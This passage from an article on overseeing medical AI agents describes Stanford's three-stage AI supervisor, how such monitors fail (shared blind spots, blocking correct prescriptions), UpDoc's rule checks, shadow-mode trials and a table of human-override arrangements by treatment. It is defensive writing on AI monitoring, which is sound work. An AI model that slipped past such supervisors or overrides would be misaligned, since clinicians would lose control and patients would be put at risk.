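Stanford University is building the supervisor, which will work in three stages. A filter that needs little computing power first looks for unusual behaviour, and a set of rules then screens for known dangers. Finally, an auditing agent, which needs the most computing power, researches a recommendation in depth and gives reasons that people can inspect for its verdict on each claim. Because the system uses more computing power only on suspicious cases, it can watch every decision in real time, which no team of doctors could do.

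An AI supervisor doesn't get tired, but the error formula applies to it too. It could block correct prescriptions as well as dangerous ones, and it may miss the same problems as the first system. If a patient's record doesn't mention that she stopped taking a drug because it made her faint, both programs might approve restarting it. The supervisor would be most useful if it used different data and a different underlying model, and if a person dealt with disagreements between the two systems. UpDoc's design adds a simpler safeguard, checking every action the agent proposes against rules written by clinicians before the agent carries it out.

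The programme should produce better evidence than most. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate it independently. Kaiser Permanente, a large health system, plans to run the agents first in "shadow mode", where staff can compare the agents' decisions with clinicians' before any patient depends on them. Randomised trials would follow, and could make a comparison missing from earlier research by randomly assigning patients to agents supervised by either an AI or a human.

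### Which arrangement suits which treatment?

The right arrangement for human override depends mostly on how long a decision can wait and whether anyone would notice a mistake later. The table gives a reasonable starting point for each treatment, though better evidence could change it.

| Treatment or decision | Arrangement that could work | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge after a skin cancer check | Human review of uncertain benign results, and a sample of the rest | A photograph can wait a day, and a missed cancer may get no later check |
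| Eye screening in diabetes | Specialists sample the negative results | Primary care staff can't read the photographs, and patients return in a year |
| Repeat prescriptions | Advance review for risky drugs or conflicting records, and sampling for the rest | Most renewals can wait a day, but few doctors have time to study them all |
| Heart failure drugs | A second AI, fixed dose limits and a clinician for disagreements | Doses change over days or weeks, which leaves time to act on a warning |
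| Automated insulin | Licensing based on outcomes, fixed limits and the wearer's own override | Nobody can approve a dose every five minutes |
| Defibrillator shocks | Licensing, and review of recorded shocks afterwards | The device must act within seconds |
| Adaptive brain stimulation | Outcome monitoring and regular conversations with the patient | A signal that tracks movement may not reveal a change in mood |
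| Therapy chatbots | A second AI reads every message, with a clinician on call | A crisis can develop within one conversation |
| Sedation | A trained person beside the patient | Software can stop the drug but can't open a blocked airway |
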